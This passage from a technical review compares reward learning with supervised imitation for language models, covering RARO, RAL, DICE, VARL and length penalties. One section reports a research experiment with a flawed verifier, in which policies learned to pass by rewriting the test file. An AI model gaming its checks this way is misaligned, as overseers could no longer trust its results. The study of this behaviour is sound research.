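where R_C is the recovered reward and ε_Q is the error in estimating the features the expert will accumulate. The main term has the same form as the clone's, but the factor C_f is at least 1 even when the states come from the expert, and ε_Q comes on top. Piot and colleagues concluded that, in theory, estimating a reward only adds errors.

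That comparison is weaker evidence against IRL than it looks, because both formulas are worst cases and a looser bound doesn't imply a worse policy. The formulas also bound different things. The clone's bound holds for the expert's true reward, whatever it is. SCIRL's bound limits how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the recovered reward, so a recovered reward of zero everywhere would satisfy it perfectly.

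### One hundred random decision problems

Piot and colleagues got a different result in their experiments, which used 100 random problems, each with 50 to 100 states, 5 to 10 actions and 2 to 5 possible next states per action. They set γ to 0.99 and computed an optimal expert for each problem. A clone and two IRL methods, SCIRL and relative entropy IRL, then learned from a single expert trajectory of 50 to 500 steps. For each problem and length, they repeated the test with 100 different trajectories and measured the shortfall as a share of the expert's return.

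The experiments used three kinds of reward. They then changed the transition probabilities 50 times for each problem, without changing which states were reachable. The clone kept its policy, while the IRL methods optimised their recovered rewards again. The benchmark was the original expert's policy, run unchanged in the new conditions, since a pure imitator can't expect to do better.

| Expert's reward | Original dynamics | Changed dynamics |
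|---|---|---|
| A random value for every state and action | Imitation ahead as data increase | Imitation ahead, and the expert's old policy still works well |
| Non-zero for at most 2% of state–action pairs | IRL ahead, and imitation struggles with little data | IRL beats even the expert's old policy, given enough data |
| Depends only on the state | IRL ahead | IRL beats the expert's old policy with less data |

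When every action has its own reward, the best action depends mostly on immediate reward, so copying it is enough, and an IRL method needs a lot of data to estimate so many separate values. When rewards are rare or depend only on the state, an action matters mainly for where it leads. A single wrong action can then greatly reduce the clone's total reward, while the IRL methods have a simpler reward to learn and can plan towards it. Piot and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, without proof.

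A language model that receives one score per answer seems closest to the second row, which would favour IRL. But the IRL methods had two advantages in this experiment that they wouldn't have with text. First, they optimised their rewards using exact knowledge of the dynamics, whereas training a language model relies on sampled rollouts. Second, the clone stored a separate score for every state and action, so it had learned nothing about states the expert never visited, and the tests started from those states as often as from any others. An SFT model can at least generalise from similar questions. IRL's advantage under changed dynamics also has no direct counterpart in plain text.

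### A critic that compares two answers

For language models, the most direct test is RARO, in which Cai and colleagues train a policy against a critic that sees the policy's answer alongside an expert's and either picks the expert's or declares a tie. The policy's reward is 1 if the critic picks the wrong answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore gets more reward from a critic that always declares a tie than from one that picks at random, which would give it 0.5 on average.

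They tested it on three tasks, starting from models that had learned to follow instructions but not to reason at length:

- **Countdown** asks for 24 from four given numbers. GPT-5 wrote the expert solutions to 131,000 puzzles.
- **DeepMath** contains about 103,000 varied mathematics problems.
- **Poetry** uses about 40,000 published poems as demonstrations. GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each, and later judged whether a model's poem or the original was better.

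Two of the baselines also reason before answering. In rationalisation, the base model writes a justification for each expert answer, and SFT then trains on the justification and answer together. In RL-Logit, the policy writes its own reasoning and is rewarded according to how probable the expert's answer is after that reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for poetry, where it gives the percentage of comparisons won against the original poem.

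| Task and model size | Base | SFT | Rationalisation | RL-Logit | RARO | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 12.5 | 2.2 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 32.3 | 43.1 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath, 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 48.6 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 25.0 | – |

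RARO beat SFT on every task, and its lead on DeepMath grew from 6 points to 15 as the models got larger. It came close to reinforcement learning with a verifier on Countdown, but was about 9 points behind it on DeepMath with the largest model. Three rounds of DPO, with the expert's answer always preferred to the policy's, never did better than RARO. However, RARO needed more hardware than SFT, running on 32 H100 GPUs at 7 billion parameters while SFT ran on eight. Each RARO step also took 15 to 32 per cent longer than a step of reinforcement learning with a verifier.

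Ablations on the smallest DeepMath model show how the critic can fail. Without written reasoning, it declared a tie every time, and accuracy fell to 35.9 per cent, about the same as SFT. When it judged each answer alone, the policy's reward became much noisier and accuracy fell to 36.9 per cent. Without the tie option, accuracy was 38.6 per cent. In the full method, the critic eventually declared a tie about 70 per cent of the time.

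Cai and colleagues chose DeepMath partly because checking an answer there is often as hard as solving the problem. The gain is therefore some evidence against the idea that a reward helps only where judging is easier than solving. It may be explained by the critic seeing both answers together. DeepMath problems have definite answers, so the critic can check whether the two agree, and a tie probably often means that they do. This makes the critic's job similar to a verifier's, as agreement with the expert's final answer did for R-AIRL.

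### How much of the gain comes from practising reasoning

Cai and colleagues trained their SFT models on answers without reasoning, so they learned to answer immediately. RARO's policy could use up to 2,048 tokens for its reasoning and answer. Comparing the two therefore measures the combined effect of the reward and the reasoning.

Results with different token budgets on Countdown suggest that reasoning matters a great deal. With 256 tokens, RARO solved 33.1 per cent of the puzzles, fewer than SFT's 40.7. It matched SFT at 512 tokens and reached 51.2 per cent at 1,024. The model trained with 2,048 tokens scored 54.4 per cent, and 61.3 when allowed 4,096. SFT stayed at 40.7 because it answers immediately and doesn't use the extra tokens. RARO tries one combination after another, noting when a result is too high or too low before moving on.

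On DeepMath with the largest model, RL-Logit, a baseline that also reasons, beat SFT by 7 points, and RARO beat RL-Logit by 8. So perhaps half of RARO's lead over SFT comes from practising reasoning and half from the critic, although the two rewards may also differ in how well they train reasoning. A little of the lead arises because SFT made the model slightly worse. Shenfeld and colleagues saw a larger drop when they trained a reasoning model on bare medical answers.

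On poetry, neither reasoning baseline beat SFT, so practice in reasoning can't by itself explain RARO's 25.0 per cent win rate. This is the most encouraging result for a developer whose task has no checkable answers. However, the judge chose the original poem in most comparisons. The judge was GPT-5, which had also written the prompts, so people's preferences might differ.

A cleaner comparison would give SFT some reasoning to imitate. DeepMath includes worked reasoning, but Cai and colleagues removed it for every method because RARO isn't designed to use it. Fanconi and colleagues used demonstrations with reasoning, and their R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine settings, so the reward step may keep some advantage even when SFT has reasoning to imitate.

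Tests of a newer method, RAL, give clearer evidence about when the advantage disappears. In RAL, the generator reasons before answering. A separate model, the judge, sees one answer at a time and estimates the probability that it came from the reference set. The generator receives that probability as its reward. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* compares RAL with SFT on three tasks with checkable answers. The table gives success rates in per cent, using the largest judge reported for each task.

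| Task | Generator | Judge | SFT | RAL | RL with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.6B | 4B | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Number puzzles written as code | 1.7B | 32B | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Finding a molecule's formula from its structure | 8B | 32B | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The SFT models had to answer with their reasoning mode switched off. A small model can hardly multiply four-digit numbers without intermediate steps, so the 0.5 per cent mostly reflects that restriction. On the molecular task, where a model can learn to give the answer directly, SFT beat RAL by 13 points and reinforcement learning with a perfect verifier by 27. A reward seems to help most when the task needs reasoning that the demonstrations leave out. RAL's narrow leads over reinforcement learning with the verifier are less surprising given that the researchers trained RAL for longer.

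RAL was also tested on writing the abstract of a grant proposal from its title, a task without checkable answers. Five language models, shown a real and a generated abstract, mistook the real one for the generated one 35 per cent of the time when RAL had produced the generated abstract and 4 per cent when SFT had. Human experts made this mistake 55 per cent of the time for RAL, compared with 44 per cent for the same model before training. They didn't assess the SFT model. The test also measures resemblance to real abstracts, which isn't quite the same as quality.

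### Separating the reward from the extra answers

Even with equal reasoning, a method that generates rollouts has more answers to learn from than SFT on the original demonstrations. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that such comparisons can confuse the effect of optimising a reward with the effect of these extra answers. SFT can also train on generated answers if something selects the good ones. A useful control for RARO would therefore be to run ordinary SFT on the rollouts its critic rates best. If this performed as well as RARO, the developer would still need the critic but could skip the reinforcement learning.

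The order of training matters as well. RARO and its SFT baseline both started from the same instruction-following model, whereas a developer with demonstrations would normally run SFT first and then consider adding a reward. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a single pass of SFT raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785. Fifteen steps of reinforcement learning with an exact verifier, starting from the same model, reached only 0.314. This doesn't show that the reward was useless, because fifteen steps is very few, as the paper acknowledges. But when a model learns a task that quickly from demonstrations, the reward has to be judged by what it adds after SFT.

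### How capable the judge has to be

A small judge was enough for the summaries but not for RAL, so judging is not always the easier task. On the number puzzles, success reached 71.8 per cent with a judge the same size as the generator, compared with 85.8 per cent with the verifier. Only the judge with 32 billion parameters, about 19 times the size of the generator, did better than the verifier. On multiplication, success reached 86.1 per cent with a judge of equal size and 94.9 per cent with one about seven times larger.

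*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a similar limit. When the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its own answers, the resulting reward did not improve the policy. Their main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy.

The tasks may explain part of the difference. A weak summary often has visible faults, such as a missing main point, while checking a product of two large numbers can take as much work as computing it. Judging also gets harder during adversarial training, because the policy's obvious mistakes disappear first. RARO works with a critic the same size as its policy, but that critic reasons before deciding and has an expert answer for comparison. A developer who can't supply expert answers should probably plan on a judge larger than the policy.

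### What remains of the critic after training

The need for an expert answer also limits how the developer can use RARO's critic later. New questions don't come with an expert answer, so the critic can't produce the score that the policy trained on. Cai and colleagues instead used it to run a knockout tournament between the policy's answers. The critic compared each pair four times, and the majority result decided which answer advanced.

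With 16 answers per question, the tournament raised the largest model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent. RARO solved 75.0 per cent of Countdown problems with a tournament and 54.4 per cent without one. The critic was much less useful for choosing between poems. The largest model's win rate stayed at 25.0 per cent, and its average quality score rose only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100.

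RAL's judge can score an answer without an expert answer to compare it with, so in principle a developer could use it on new questions. In theory, a discriminator's scores should become uninformative as the generated answers become more like the expert ones. On multiplication, the judge's accuracy at spotting generated answers did fall towards chance, but it still tended to give higher scores to answers closer to the correct product.

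## Adding a length penalty or another term to the recovered reward

A reward that can score new answers is most useful when a developer wants something the demonstrations don't show. Demonstrations fix one balance between quality and length, but a reward measures quality separately from length. In principle, the developer can therefore subtract a length penalty from the reward, retrain, and get a different balance without collecting new demonstrations.

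In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that after SFT on long chains of reasoning, small models often repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. One wrote "wait" 577 times without giving an answer. The SFT loss treats the token that ends an answer like any other token, so it gives the model little guidance on when to stop. Reinforcement learning can reward stopping. When the researchers added a length penalty to a reward for correct answers, the models used about half as many tokens as after SFT, with little or no loss of accuracy.

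That reward came from checking answers, so nobody had to infer it from an expert. The researchers also shortened answers by up to half at the same accuracy, without any reward, by making the end token more likely. In looping answers, that token was already among the model's five most likely at 87.5 per cent of the points where a repeated passage ended. A recovered reward is worth the extra work only if it does better than simple methods like this one.

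### Three answers and a price per token

Suppose a question has only three answers, of 300, 200 and 100 tokens, and the expert gives them with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. By the log-ratio formula, the recovered reward of each answer is the logarithm of three times the expert's probability. Training the reference policy on these rewards alone would reproduce the expert. The developer instead subtracts 0.01 per token from each reward before training.

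| Answer | Expert's probability | Recovered reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.60 | 0.59 | 3 | −2.41 | 0.28 |
| 200 tokens | 0.30 | −0.11 | 2 | −2.11 | 0.38 |
| 100 tokens | 0.10 | −1.20 | 1 | −2.20 | 0.34 |

The average length falls from 250 tokens to 194. The 200-token answer is now the most common, although the expert gave it only half as often as the 300-token one. The recombination has worked in the sense that the new policy still reflects the expert's preferences but balances them against length in a way that nobody demonstrated.

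### Penalising the clone directly

The developer could have got the same policy without the reward. Let P(y) be the penalty on answer y. The best policy for the recovered reward minus the penalty is proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − P(y))/β)

The recovered reward is β log(π_E/π_ref) plus a constant, so exp(r/β) is proportional to π_E/π_ref. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

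π(y | x) ∝ π_E(y | x) · exp(−P(y)/β)

Now suppose the developer has a perfect clone of the expert and trains it only to avoid the penalty, with a KL term that keeps it close to where it started. The objective is

−E[P(y)] − β KL(π, π_clone)

This is the usual KL-penalised objective with −P as the reward and the clone as the reference policy, so the best policy is proportional to π_clone · exp(−P/β). Since the clone equals the expert, the two policies are identical. In the example, the products 0.6e⁻³, 0.3e⁻² and 0.1e⁻¹ again normalise to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. So the explicit reward adds nothing for a perfect clone at the same β. The same holds if P is the price of a tool call, a penalty for jargon or any other term the developer can compute.

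The two routes do differ if the developer recovers the reward at β = 1 and then trains at β = 0.5. The recovered reward gives 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35, while the penalised clone gives 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66. This is because a lower β strengthens only the reward terms, and the penalty is the only reward term in the clone's objective. A perfect clone would still be enough, since the developer could compute its log-ratio to the reference policy and add that to the objective.

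The argument depends on the KL term, because without it, a policy trained only to be brief would end its answers immediately. Some developers no longer use one. *Magistral* (2025), the technical report on Mistral's first reasoning model, explains that the team removed the KL penalty because the policy moved far from its starting point anyway and storing a reference model took too much compute. In such a system, the reward alone has to keep the answers good.

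Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, tested something close to the penalised clone. They trained a small model to predict how much text will follow each token. As the main model writes, their method makes a candidate token more likely if the small model predicts that little text will follow it. The method doesn't change the main model's parameters or score the quality of its answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter model with this method still solved about 63 per cent when its answers averaged roughly 200 tokens. With a hard cut-off at the same average length, it solved 6 per cent.

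A hard cut-off is a weak baseline because unfinished answers count as wrong. But at equal lengths, the method was also more accurate than asking the model to stay within a length limit or raising the probability of the end token. The method made generation 1.9 times slower. Evidently, the model could already write shorter correct solutions, and the method only had to make them more likely.

### Rare mistakes that happen to be short

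A reward can help because real clones aren't perfect. Suppose that, before the penalty, the clone gives a wrong 10-token answer 1 per cent of the time, and the expert would never give that answer. The probabilities of the other three answers shrink to 0.99 times their old values.

The penalty on the wrong answer is only 0.1, while the good answers lose 1, 2 or 3. After training, the wrong answer has a probability of about 8 per cent. If a recovered reward scores it 3 lower than the clone's log-ratio does, its probability after the same penalty is about 0.4 per cent. The difference grows with the length penalty. At 0.02 per token, the penalised clone gives the wrong answer 29 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the policy trained on the better reward.

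Other extra terms have the same effect, because each makes the clone's mistakes more common if those mistakes score well on it. A penalty for tool calls, for instance, would favour answers in which the clone skipped a necessary search.

The lower score for the wrong answer has to come from the rollouts used in the reward step. A mistake that occurs in 1 per cent of rollouts would appear about ten times in 1,000, which may be enough for the reward model to learn from. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 rollouts would probably not appear at all, and its score would depend on how the reward model generalises. The scores of good short answers would also depend on this if the expert never wrote any, and a reward that gave them low scores too would not help the developer.

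### Choosing the price of a token

The worked example relied on the recovered reward having the right scale, but demonstrations don't determine the scale. If an algorithm returned double the rewards, the same penalty would give the three answers probabilities of 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, with an average length of 242 tokens instead of 194.

Doubling the penalty as well would give 0.23, 0.42 and 0.35, because the reward and the penalty would then both be larger relative to the KL penalty. To restore the original result, the developer would have to double β too. Penalising the clone directly is easier, since only the ratio of the penalty to β matters.

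The effect of a length penalty also depends on the form of the reward. Wiliński and colleagues use log D, where D is the discriminator's output, so the reward never rises above 0 and flattens out for good answers. An answer with log-odds of 3 scores −0.049 and one with log-odds of 5 scores −0.007. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the better answer loses its advantage if it is 42 tokens longer. If the reward were the log-odds themselves, it would have to be 2,000 tokens longer.

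Fanconi and colleagues average their token rewards over the whole answer to make scores comparable across lengths. If a developer subtracted 0.01 from each token's reward before averaging, every answer's score would fall by 0.01, whatever its length. This would not discourage long answers, so a length penalty has to be applied after the averaging.

A length penalty is easier to set when a verifier provides the reward, because a correct answer has a known value. In *Magistral*, a response earns 0.1 for following the required format, 0.9 for being correct and 0.1 for using one language throughout. It loses up to 0.1 as it approaches the maximum length, so a correct answer that reaches the limit still scores far more than a short wrong one. With a recovered reward, nobody knows in advance how large the penalty can be before a bad short answer scores higher than a good long one.

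### Length terms in training on comparisons

Most experiments that add a length term to a learned reward use people's comparisons of answers instead of demonstrations. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same penalised objective and solve it for the reward. They assume that people choose between answers according to r, while the policy should maximise r − α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens. The DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l then becomes

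−log σ( β log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)) + α|y_w| − α|y_l| )

The last two terms change how much the policy learns from each pair. If α is 0.01 and the two log-ratios are equal, ordinary DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.5. With the length terms, the weight is 0.27 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer, where they can't have chosen it for being longer.

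The loss was tested with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue and on summaries of forum posts. The preferred answers in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 80 tokens against 76 for dialogue and 38 against 35 for summaries. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long. Its implicit reward was nearly unrelated to length on the training data but rose with length on the policy's own answers. With the length term, answers stayed close in length to the SFT model's.

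A stronger KL penalty also shortens DPO's answers, so Park and colleagues compared it with a length term at equal average lengths. With GPT-4 as the judge, the models trained with a length term and a weak KL penalty had win rates nearly 20 per cent higher on dialogue and nearly 15 per cent higher on summaries. The KL penalty limits every kind of change, including good ones, while a length term limits only the unwanted increase in length. At the same KL strength, adding the length term did not significantly change win rates, even though GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers.

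Ordinary DPO on dialogue reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising. The version with the length term kept improving for two passes and ended with a higher win rate and answers nearly half as long.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another correction, which changes how DPO computes the likelihood of long answers. The change made outputs 10 to 40 per cent shorter while improving performance.

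In both methods the length correction is part of the original training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, add it afterwards. Their method, DICE, begins with a model that has finished DPO and uses its implicit reward. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer gets the score

β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − α|y|

with |y| now measured in characters. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a new pair, and another round of DPO trains on these pairs. Within a round, this is exactly the recombination that the argument for IRL describes, with a stored reward and a new price for length, except that the reward came from comparisons.

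Chen and colleagues choose α automatically by searching for the value that gives winning and losing answers the same average length. Without a penalty, the winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. At α = 0.023, they were 21 characters shorter. This method avoids guessing the scale of the reward, but it only removes a bias towards length, so a user who wants two-sentence answers may need a much larger penalty.

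The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter model after one round. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for long answers.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | 10.7% | – |
| α = 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| α = 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| α = 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |

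Training again on the implicit reward alone hardly improved the length-controlled win rate. With a moderate length penalty, the model had higher win rates on both measures than without one, and its answers were shorter. Doubling that penalty made the answers less than half as long and lowered the raw win rate below the starting model's. The loss from Park and colleagues, applied to pairs chosen without a penalty, reached a length-controlled win rate of at most 16.3 per cent, though only two strengths were tried.

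A second round, with some of the original comparisons mixed in, raised the length-controlled rate to 20.7 per cent. The same method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's rate from 18.2 to 27.6 per cent. A third round lost most of the gain for both models. The implicit reward also ranked the model's own answers fairly well. Its rankings matched GPT-4o's on 70 per cent of pairs, compared with 62 per cent for a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons, so separate reward models don't always have the advantage.

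These results show that a length term can improve a learned reward, but not how much the learned reward itself contributed. A model that has finished DPO is already the best policy for its own implicit reward, so training it on that reward again is roughly like lowering β. Chen and colleagues didn't compare DICE with a model trained on the length penalty alone.

### A verifier multiplied by a learned score

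Researchers added other terms to imitation objectives in control tasks before they did so in language models. *InfoGAIL* (2017) describes a driving policy that learned partly from a discriminator and partly from a hand-written penalty for hitting other cars or leaving the road. The penalty significantly increased the distance the policy could drive. An imitator can't be expected to surpass a flawed expert, and a rule against crashing is much easier to write than a complete formula for good driving.

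Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, apply a similar idea to language models. Verifiers usually ignore whether a correct answer is also readable or natural. Their method, VARL, multiplies the verifier's score by a discriminator's:

r(x, y) = v(x, y) · D(x, φ(y))

Here v is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it doesn't, and D is the estimated probability that the answer came from the demonstrations. The function φ selects or summarises the part of the answer that the discriminator receives. The researchers compared VARL with SFT and with reinforcement learning on either the verifier or the discriminator alone.

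The first test was fixing bugs in Python programs. The training data for the 7-billion-parameter model were 22,000 faulty programs, each with a human's correction, and the verifier ran unit tests. VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about the same as training on the verifier alone. But the model trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while VARL's changes were about as small as the human ones. SFT and the discriminator alone also produced small changes, but neither improved accuracy much.

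In one example, the faulty program sorted a list with a Python command that returns nothing, then tried to use the result. The SFT model corrected a different error but not this one. The model trained on the verifier alone replaced the program with a new one that also failed. VARL moved the sorting to its own line and kept nearly everything else, and the resulting program passed.

A discriminator on its own may not improve accuracy, because a human's correction clearly shows the size of the edit but only implies that the edit is correct. RARO's critic did improve accuracy without a verifier, but it had an expert's answer to compare with each attempt. A reward recovered from demonstrations might therefore measure style well and correctness poorly, and adding a length penalty would then help short, well-written, wrong answers outscore correct ones.

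The story experiment used 25,000 writing prompts paired with human-written stories. No program can verify a story, so the "verifier" was a language model that compared each generated story with the human one. A different, stronger model judged the final results. VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the verifier alone did slightly better, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human ones. About 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied, and closer to human stories in features such as genre, tone and pacing.

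The discriminator in that experiment received a short description of each story. When it received the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories rose and fell during training. A score that depends heavily on length would interfere with any length penalty a developer added.

### When the verifier can be fooled

The last test used a verifier with a deliberate flaw. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the file of tests that checked it. The verifier ran whatever tests the model returned, so the model could pass by changing them. The demonstrations came from another language model, which cheated this way in 10 per cent of them.

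Training on the verifier alone soon produced a policy that cheated and ignored the arithmetic. VARL raised the share of problems the model really solved from 20 to 60 per cent, nearly as good as training with a verifier that couldn't be exploited. VARL's cheating rate was 1 per cent, lower than in the demonstrations.

Damani and colleagues also tried the method that the worked example recommends. They trained the SFT model on the verifier alone, with a KL penalty to preserve what it had learned from the demonstrations. The policy cheated more than 96 per cent of the time at all three values of β they tested (0, 0.001 and 0.01). On stories, a stronger KL penalty kept the style closer to human writing, but it held down the win rate, and the style was still not as close as VARL's.

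The formula for the best policy helps to explain the cheating. The KL penalty preserves the SFT model's proportions among the answers to a question that pass the verifier. Suppose the SFT model solves a hard problem honestly 0.1 per cent of the time and passes by cheating 2 per cent of the time. Then about 95 per cent of its passing answers are cheats. At β = 0.01, passing multiplies an answer's probability by e¹⁰⁰ relative to failing, so the best policy would almost always pass. The extra term would again make a rare mistake common, raising cheating from 2 per cent of all answers to about 95 per cent.

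The researchers give a different reason, which could also be true. The KL penalty adds up token-by-token differences, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one. The discriminator scores the whole output and can learn that one small change to the tests matters a lot.

Its success also depended on continued training. The discriminator trained alone for 20 steps, then updated whenever its accuracy on the policy's latest outputs fell below 80 per cent. Cheating briefly increased around step 30 and then fell almost to zero. The researchers think the discriminator learned to recognise cheating once it became common. A discriminator frozen before then might have missed the cheating, so VARL doesn't test whether a developer can store a reward and add a new term later.

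### Adding or multiplying

VARL could have added its two scores instead of multiplying them. The table shows the difference for the flawed verifier, with invented discriminator scores.

| Answer | Verifier | Discriminator | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheats by changing the tests | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Honest but wrong | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

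Adding the terms gives a model that can't solve the problem twice as much reward for cheating as for an honest failure, while multiplying them gives it almost nothing for cheating. Damani and colleagues found that multiplying worked better on this task. On bug fixing, it made little difference whether the terms were added or multiplied, probably because edits that stay close to the original program gradually look more human, and the policy can learn this from either version.

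Multiplying works only if the score can't be negative. If the discriminator's score were the log-odds, a correct answer in an unusual style might get −3.9, while every wrong answer would get 0. Training would then push the policy away from correct answers.

For the same reason, multiplying is risky with most recovered rewards, which contain an unknown constant for each question. Suppose the recovered reward is 5 for an 80-token reply and 4 for a 30-token one, and the developer multiplies these by 0.7 and 1 to favour brevity. The short reply then scores higher, by 4 to 3.5. Subtracting 3 from both recovered rewards would not change the policy they produce on their own, but after multiplying, the long reply would score higher, by 1.4 to 1. Adding a length penalty avoids this, so a developer should normally add terms to a recovered reward, and multiply only if the score has a meaningful zero,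 as a probability does.

### What shorter answers do to accuracy

The clearest recent evidence on the downsides of length penalties comes from models trained with verifiers. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on mathematics, and one of them also on programming. They varied the strength of the penalty and kept the rest of the training the same.

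One length penalty multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer relative to other correct answers to the same question. Another subtracts an amount for each token, and the amount is larger for questions the model usually gets right. The deduction per token is eight times as large for a question the model always solves as for one it solves one time in eight. With the second penalty, a short wrong answer still scores higher than a long wrong one, whereas the first gives both zero.

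In many settings, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 24.7 per cent of problems with a penalty that kept answers to about 6,600 tokens, and 19.5 per cent without a penalty, when it used more than 12,000 tokens. A moderate penalty can therefore improve accuracy, but too strong a penalty reduces it. The 1.7-billion-parameter model, however, did as well or slightly better with no penalty. For the model on which the researchers tried every method, the pattern was similar whether the reward was multiplied by the penalty or had the penalty subtracted from it.

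They explain the peak by looking at many answers to the same problem. With longer reasoning, the most common answer was correct more often, but individual answers also varied more. The right length penalty therefore depends on how the developer uses the model, because a developer who takes the most common of many sampled answers can benefit from longer reasoning than one who samples a single answer.

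Replies to a student have no verifiable answer, so these figures don't transfer directly. But DICE's win rates on general questions follow a similar pattern. They are highest at a moderate penalty and much lower at twice that strength.

### A stored reward with a length penalty

No published experiment appears to have learned a reward from demonstrations alone, frozen it and then added a length penalty. DICE learned its reward from comparisons, and VARL kept retraining its discriminator. Li and colleagues trained a policy on a frozen reward taken from an SFT model, but they aimed to improve the model's answers, not to shorten them.

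Wiliński and colleagues' reward is similar in one respect, because they also used it without further fitting. They had fitted it to up to 4,000 demonstrations, with separate versions for adult and child readers. When they used it to pick the best of 16 answers from another model, a judge preferred its choice to a random alternative in 58 per cent of the comparisons that weren't ties. They suspect that the 16 answers were often too similar for the choice to matter much.

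They also used the reward for reinforcement learning, refitting it as the policy changed. This raised an SFT model's win rate against the original model from 79 to 86 per cent. Training the same SFT model on a plain average of helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered its win rate to 74 per cent, although both scores are among the eight properties in the learned reward. The demonstrations evidently contained useful information about how to balance those properties. A developer combining terms by hand would have to guess that balance.

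Length is another of the eight properties, so this reward already contains the expert's preference about length. It also has terms for length squared and for length multiplied by each of the other properties. A developer can inspect these terms, but deleting only the coefficient for length wouldn't remove its influence, because the squared and product terms would remain. A new length penalty would have to offset their effect.

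A direct test would be to train one policy on a frozen recovered reward minus a length penalty, and another, starting from the SFT model, on only the penalty and a KL term. Researchers would repeat this with several penalty strengths and have people compare the two policies' answers at the same average length. If the SFT model were a nearly perfect clone, the two policies should do equally well. If it made occasional short mistakes, and the reward scored those mistakes correctly, the policy trained on the reward should do better, and its advantage should grow as the answers got shorter.

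## Reusing the reward in new conditions

A length penalty changes what the developer wants while the task stays the same. The older argument for learning a reward applies when the goal stays the same but the conditions change, for example when a wall moves, a robot damages a leg, or a traveller picks another destination. The developer can then train a new policy on the stored reward without new demonstrations, provided the reward describes the expert's goal and not just the best way to reach it in the old conditions.

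### How a reward can contain the old environment

Potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged in the environment where the expert worked. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why it can cause trouble elsewhere. Let T(s, a) be the state that action a leads to from state s. If the recovered reward depends on both states and actions, shaping can give it the form

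r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The reward r̂ now depends on the old dynamics T. If action a later leads to a different state, r̂ still includes the potential of the state that a used to lead to.

Suppose a robot that can't turn back comes to a junction where the left corridor leads to an exit and the right one is a dead end. The true reward is 1 at the exit and 0 elsewhere. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be 1 at the junction, in the left corridor and at the exit, and 0 elsewhere. The shaped reward is then −1 for turning right and 0 for every other action. Somebody then blocks the left corridor and opens the right one.

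| Route | True reward before | True reward after | Recovered reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Both rewards are initially higher for the left corridor. After that corridor is blocked, the recovered reward is still higher for it, so a policy trained on the recovered reward goes left.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

This mistake can't occur with a reward that depends only on the state, because the robot is at the same junction whichever way it turns. Fu and colleagues therefore make the reward g in adversarial IRL depend only on the state, and use the separate function h to represent the shaping.

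Their proof that this works assumes that the true reward r also depends only on the state. Suppose the recovered reward r′ leads to the same policy. In a deterministic environment, there is then a function f such that

r′(s) − r(s) = γf(s′) − f(s)

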